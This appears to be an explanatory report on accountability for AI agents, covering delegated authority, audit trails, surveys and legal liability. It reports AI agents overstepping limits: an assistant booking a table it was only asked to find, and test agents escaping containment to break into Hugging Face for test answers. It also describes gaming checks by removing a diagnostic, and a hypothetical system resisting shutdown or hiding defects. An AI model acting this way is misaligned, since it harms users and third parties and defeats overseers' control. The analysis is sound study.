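In the sneaker purchase, the agent's authority narrowed at each step. The user allowed any price up to $200, and the closed mandate allowed only $199 for one checkout. The same should happen when an agent hands part of a job to another agent. If A₀ is the set of actions the user authorised, A₁ is what the user's agent may do and A₂ is what a helper agent may do, then:

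A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

The helper's credential should also expire no later than the one it came from, and revoking the original should revoke the helper's too. A merchant can then check each signature in turn, back to the user.

A spending limit also has to cover all the helpers together. If the user's budget is B and the agent gives n helpers the limits b₁ to bₙ, then:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

If the agent has a budget of $200, it could give two helpers $120 and $80, but not $200 each. A merchant that sees only one helper's credential cannot check the sum, so someone has to keep a running total. AP2 requires a running total for mandates that let an agent make repeated purchases within a budget, but its current version does not cover delegation between agents.

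Narrow delegation also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a helper has authority only to look up prices, an investigator can rule it out as the source of a wrong payment.

### When agents set one another off

Agents can influence one another without formal delegation. The 11 main case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, libellous claims that agents shared with each other, and a person who posed as an agent's owner.

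Suppose a stranger tells one agent a false story about someone, the agent passes it to a second agent, and the second emails it to a dozen people. At least four parties were involved: the stranger, the two agents' owners and the model provider. The second agent's owner never asked for the email, and the first agent's owner never contacted the recipients. The second agent's log may contain only a message from the first agent, in which case nobody can find the stranger without the first agent's log.

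To follow the chain, an investigator needs each record to include the event that triggered the action, with an identifier that carries over from one agent to the next. Each record also has to show how the software verified the sender. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority, since someone reading a log that contains only a display name would blame the owner for an impostor's instructions.

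Some actions are not prompted by a message. By default, OpenClaw runs its agent every 30 minutes to follow a checklist, which the agent can edit. An investigator tracing such an action to a person would need to know who last changed the checklist and why. In the study, people still started most actions, partly because the scheduled ones often failed to run.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were trying to cause them, and had given the agents far more access than a careful company would. The agents also resisted some attacks, and one refused to help fake an email's sender. Even a complete chain would only establish who did what, and dividing the blame among the four parties is a legal question.

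### What detailed logs cost in privacy

A full log of a mail agent's work contains much of the mailbox. It may include messages from people who never agreed to the agent reading their mail, and those messages can stay in the log after the user deletes the originals. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of this in one place.

AP2 reduces the problem by splitting the record. The merchant gets the list of items, while the credential provider gets the amount, the payee and a hash of the checkout. The provider can later use the hash to confirm which checkout it paid for, without storing a list of what the user bought.

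A hash can still reveal predictable data. Someone could calculate the hash of every likely order from a shop's catalogue and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires merchants to use a type of signature that includes randomness, so identical orders produce different hashes.

Hashes also cannot replace the data. If the user's agent and the merchant both delete the checkout, the hash shows that a checkout existed but not what was in it. A company could keep a long-term record of the agent, grant, approval and effect of each action, and keep the contents only for as long as someone might dispute them. An email to a client would justify a longer period than a search for a free meeting slot.

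### What organisations can trace today

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, it names agent identity, authorisation and security as priority areas for standards.

In a survey published in October 2026, 70% of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Many organisations therefore have an overview of their agents but could not reconstruct a particular incident.

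The survey comes from Illumio, a security company that sells tools for limiting which systems can reach one another. It questioned 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio has an interest in showing that companies control their agents badly, and the answers are self-assessments. The 70% also does not mean that most organisations let agents act without limits, since only 29% were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised.

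Both headline figures are percentages of all respondents, so they give only a range for the share of organisations that have delegated such decisions but lack a full audit trail. That share is between 21% (70 − 49) and 51%.

Other surveys report worse results, though security companies sponsored many of them too. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports that 12.5% of organisations in a Salt Security survey fully tracked their agents' actions. The gap between that figure and Illumio's 49% suggests that the result depends heavily on who was surveyed and how the question was worded.

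Records are poor partly because agents often lack their own identity. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In a later note, which Stojan summarises, the alliance reported that 43% relied on shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. When an agent works under a user's identity, its actions are logged under the name of an employee who may have had nothing to do with them.

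Website operators know even less about the agents that visit their sites. Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented.

Written limits are scarce as well. Only a quarter of Illumio's respondents counted an explicit definition of what agents may do among their two main controls. Without that definition, a company could audit every action and still not know which were overreach. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He recommends keeping an agent out of live use until the company can name the person who owns it, a step that requires no new standard.

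## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

A complete log can show that an agent exceeded its scope, but not who should pay for the result. The investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, retells the case from a Forbes report. The fee could fall on Yeh, the company that makes Instinct, the booking site or the restaurant. There have long been legal rules for human assistants who do the same thing.

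### How agency law treats a human assistant

Under agency law, a contract that a human agent makes binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. There are two main kinds of authority.

Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, also based on what the principal has said or done. If a company gives an employee the title "head buyer", it may have to honour an order that it privately told the employee not to place.

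If Yeh had asked a human assistant only to find a table, the assistant would have had no actual authority to book one. But if Yeh had told the restaurant that this assistant handled all reservations, the assistant would have had apparent authority, and Yeh would owe the fee. Yeh would also owe it after ratifying the booking, which means learning of it and deciding to keep it.

Yeh could then recover the $200 from the assistant. A human agent's duties to the principal include staying within the authority given, taking reasonable care, being loyal and passing on important information. An agent who breaks one of these duties has to make good the loss and may also lose the job. Agency law therefore protects the restaurant first, then moves the loss to the person who caused it.

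### Why the comparison breaks down

The second step fails with an AI agent because Instinct is not a legal person, so it cannot owe Yeh a duty, own $200 or appear in court. The Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so calling such software an "agent" is only an analogy in law.

The missing sanction also matters before anything goes wrong. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues as follows:

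1. Trust in a human operator rests partly on institutions that can punish misuse of authority. Operators know this, so it affects what they decide to do.
2. An AI system has no career, professional standing or liberty to lose. Engineers can change it or switch it off after an accident, but that is a repair and does not deter it.
3. The consequences therefore fall on the people and organisations around the system, while the component that chose the action bears none.

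DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. His example is an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent can make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which hides the evidence that the physics is wrong. A scientist who did that would know they could be held personally responsible.

One argument compares agents to autopilots, which nobody holds accountable either. We hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible, and they build the autopilot carefully as a result. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but distinguishes who pays after a failure from what stops the action beforehand. A company's liability protects people in advance only if it leads the company to adopt narrow permissions, reversible actions and a reviewer separate from the process that proposed the action.

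The reply is strongest for mistakes the company could anticipate, because it can build a safeguard against each one. Fear of consequences also guards against some mistakes that nobody anticipated. A human assistant who noticed a cancellation fee would probably hesitate, even if no one had mentioned fees. An AI agent may hesitate too if its training has made it cautious, but the user has to rely on that training.

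Future systems might care about their own survival or reputation, and penalties could then deter them. DeBardeleben doubts that this would be an improvement, because a system with something to lose might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

### Who controlled the booking

If the agent cannot answer for the booking, the law has to choose among the people around it. Suppose an employer had supplied the assistant, so that the user and the deployer were different parties:

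| Party | What it controlled | What it could not control |
|---|---|---|
| User | The wording of the request, and which accounts to connect | How the model read the word "find" |
| Deployer (the employer) | Whether staff got the agent, and which permissions it had | The model's training |
| Provider (the agent's maker) | Whether a search could turn into a booking without a confirmation | What this user wanted on this evening |
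| Platform (the booking site) | Whether software could book, and how clearly the site showed the fee | What the user had authorised |

The provider had the most direct control over this mistake, because it could have required confirmation before any booking with a fee. But the employer could have denied the agent permission to book, and the site could have asked the account holder to confirm.

Platforms can also refuse agents altogether. In October 2026, large financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts, and Vogel reports that Schwab is blocking unauthorised ones. Blocking agents protects the platform but stops customers from delegating tasks they are entitled to do themselves.

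*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to examine who should decide whether an agent may access a platform. If the platform decides, users and agent makers invest too little because the platform can shut them out later. If the user decides, agent makers invest too little in safety because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. Zhang and Xu favour guaranteeing access to agents that meet a verifiable standard and letting platforms refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the model but do not estimate the size of these effects in any real market.

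### Four ways to allocate the loss

#### The principal pays

Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. A similar rule for AI would make the principal pay for harm the agent causes. An injured outsider would know whom to sue, and the person who benefits from delegating would also carry the risk.

But comparing a user to an employer overstates the user's control. An employer chooses, trains and supervises its staff, while someone who subscribes to an assistant can do little more than word the request and adjust some settings. The rule suits a company that runs thousands of agents better than a person who asks one to book a table for dinner.

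Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that it is still an open question whether the law should hold deployers liable without fault. They warn that such liability could deter people from using agents at all if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They have a stake in this argument because they also propose a system for registering agents and governing them by contract, which would give deployers a way to do this.

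#### The careless party pays

Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Some US courts use a formula associated with Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one search in 500 ends in an unwanted booking with a $200 fee. The expected loss is 40 cents per search. If one search in ten leads to a booking and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a ten-second confirmation before each booking costs less than one cent per search. Even if users caught only one unwanted booking in seven, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, confirmation would prevent nearly six cents of expected loss per search.

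Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. This is their reply to a provider who might say that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. Companies have now published many cases of agents exceeding their instructions, so a deployer ought to know that it can happen.

Negligence works less well when everyone was reasonably careful and the agent still caused harm, because nobody is at fault and the victim bears the loss. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap. Negligence is also expensive to prove. Yeh would have to show what a careful provider would have done, using records that the provider holds, and no one would pay a lawyer to do that to recover $200.

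#### The maker of a defective product pays

Under product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. This suits agents because the user cannot inspect the model and the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers.

Deciding when an agent is defective is difficult. A brake that fails is plainly defective, but an agent that misreads one request in a thousand may be safer than a human assistant, and no known training method would remove every error. If courts treat each bad action as a defect, the manufacturer becomes liable for all the harm those actions cause. If they ask only whether the agent was as safe as people could expect, some victims get no compensation.

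#### The party best placed to prevent the harm pays

Economists often recommend putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the booking, that is probably the provider, since one change to its software would protect every user. If the request had been "book anything, I don't mind the fee", the loss would fall on the user instead.

Burgess (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He reasons that whoever receives something can refuse it, so responsibility lies with the receiver. The company that builds the agent is responsible for acting on the model's output, the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has "the final responsibility" for choosing to use the whole chain. Burgess accepts that negligent policies can shift the blame. But being free to refuse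 a service gives people little control if they cannot tell that it is about to fail. Yeh, for example, had no chance to decline the booking after choosing to use Instinct.

A rule based on control can also punish the wrong person when that person has control only on paper. An employer might name an employee as the agent's supervisor, send them 200 approval prompts a day and blame them for approving one they should have refused. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Burgess likewise warns about the instinct to look for a human scapegoat.

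Courts could guard against this by asking what the supervisor could actually do. A supervisor had control if they saw the whole action, understood it, had time to consider it and could refuse it without being penalised. The employer usually decides how many prompts the supervisor gets and what those prompts show.

### The law in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product, whether customers pay for it or get it free. It covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into service there, after 8 December 2026. Some legal summaries give 9 December, the date in the original text before the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it.

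Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that agents already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it creates or increases a hazard. An email agent that gains the ability to make payments might meet that test.

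The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage. If a defect caused the agent's mistake, the result would probably be:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a user's family photos for good | Yes, because it covers the destruction of private data |
| Deletes a client's messages from a work mailbox | No, because people use that data professionally |
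| Books a table and triggers a $200 fee | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends a user's medical history to a colleague | Only if it causes harm such as a recognised psychological injury |

Much of what goes wrong with office and shopping agents therefore falls outside it. It also doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity, which could exclude a hobbyist's free agent.

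For losses that it does cover, the directive helps claimants in several ways:

- **Evidence:** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity:** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut this.
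- **Updates:** A manufacturer cannot escape liability because the defect appeared later, if it came from an update within the manufacturer's control or from the lack of a necessary safety update.
- **Outsiders:** The company's liability does not shrink because a third party contributed to the damage. If a planted email exploits a defect and makes an agent delete the user's photos, the attacker's part in it is no defence.

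Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A provider might use this defence for unexpected model behaviour, though each published incident makes it harder to sustain. A court can also reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault.

Claims for other losses depend on national contract and negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

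The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance and gives victims no general right to compensation. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An employer that appoints a supervisor without these would be breaking its own duty. An assistant that only books restaurants would not normally count as high-risk.

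The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring, the new start date would be 2 December 2027 at the latest. Deployers should therefore check the consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

### The law in the United States

US contract law dealt with automated buying long before language models. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

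That condition does not settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do. The drafters were thinking mainly of programs that follow fixed instructions, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. Yeh could argue that a booking outside his request was not attributable to him, and the restaurant could reply that he chose to connect the software to the account. The 1999 act also lets individuals undo some errors they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but that provision was not written for errors made by their own agent.

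For harm outside contracts, California has since 1 January 2026 barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists labour unions as supporters of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents.

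The rule creates no new right to sue, and a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. It applies to users as well as companies, so someone whose agent emails a false accusation to a neighbour's employer can't simply blame the agent. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, which in practice may come close to the argument that California banned. The rule's effect will depend on whether courts require that the company could have foreseen the exact action or only that kind of harm.

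Congress has not settled the matter either. Vogel notes that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

### What courts have decided so far

In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him wrong information. He had asked about discounted fares after a death in the family, and the chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate.

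The ruling clearly rejects the "AI did it" defence, but other courts don't have to follow it, and the facts were simple. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to speak to its own customers. Nobody had to decide whether a user or a provider was responsible, and the chatbot did not act on anyone's account.

Agency law can also apply directly to a provider. Blycha and colleagues note that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a plaintiff proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening of job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software, so there was a defendant that could owe duties and pay damages. The July 2024 ruling did not find that Workday had done anything wrong.

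### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest pending case arose from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

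On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the picture of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state presents these facts "based on information and belief", which means that it has yet to prove them. They need separating from what others have confirmed:

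| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges it, and outside investigators describe it |
| The agents accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face's own finding |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times in testing | California says that OpenAI admitted this to the state |
| OpenAI could have foreseen the attack | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Allegation |
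| OpenAI broke California law | Allegation, with no ruling yet |

The outside investigators, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, give their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The statement about Hugging Face's datasets comes from Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to the complaint, as reported in the same article, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

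OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply could help OpenAI if it shows that the company's precautions were normal for the industry. But it could also hurt, because it would be hard for OpenAI to call a problem unforeseeable if every lab has identified it.

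California bases its claims on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The changes to its operations and the surrender of profits would probably matter more, although a court could count violations differently.

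The case may clarify how carefully a developer must contain and monitor its agents. It is unlikely to settle a dispute like Yeh's, because no customer had delegated anything to the agents. OpenAI built them, ran them and set their task, so it was provider, deployer and principal at once.

### What contracts and insurance can settle in advance

Most users and companies will not wait for the courts, and they can settle much of this by contract. A contract can require the provider to refund unauthorised purchases, cap what the provider pays and name who investigates. It can also include an indemnity, a promise to cover what the other side owes somebody else.

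Many contracts may not cover who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. EqualAI, the organisation that Vogel leads, took senior executives through a simulated crisis at an invented company. The company's vendor contracts had this gap, and people had assumed that someone else was responsible for oversight. The exercise did not survey real contracts, but a company can easily check its own for the same gap.

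Consumers rarely get to negotiate software terms, which commonly limit what the provider will pay. Burgess points out that users often accept these terms with little thought and then carry the risk of using the tool. Under the EU directive, however, a contract cannot limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to an injured person for the damage the directive covers.

Contracts also can't take away the rights of people who never signed them. Suppose an employer's mail agent sends a client's confidential file to a competitor. The employer's contract with the agent's provider may require the provider to reimburse it, but the client can still sue the employer. If the provider has gone bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the employer bears the cost.

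The EU rules also separate liability to the injured person from how companies divide the cost among themselves. Several companies can each be liable to the injured person for the full amount, and the one that pays can then try to recover money from the others. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover money from that firm, but this doesn't change the injured person's claim.

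Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others, up to a limit, but does not determine who is liable. It is most useful for rare, large losses, since a $200 fee would fall below most deductibles. Buyers also have to check the exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A company whose policy has such a clause could win a dispute with its provider over who should carry the insurance and still find that nobody is covered for what the agent did.
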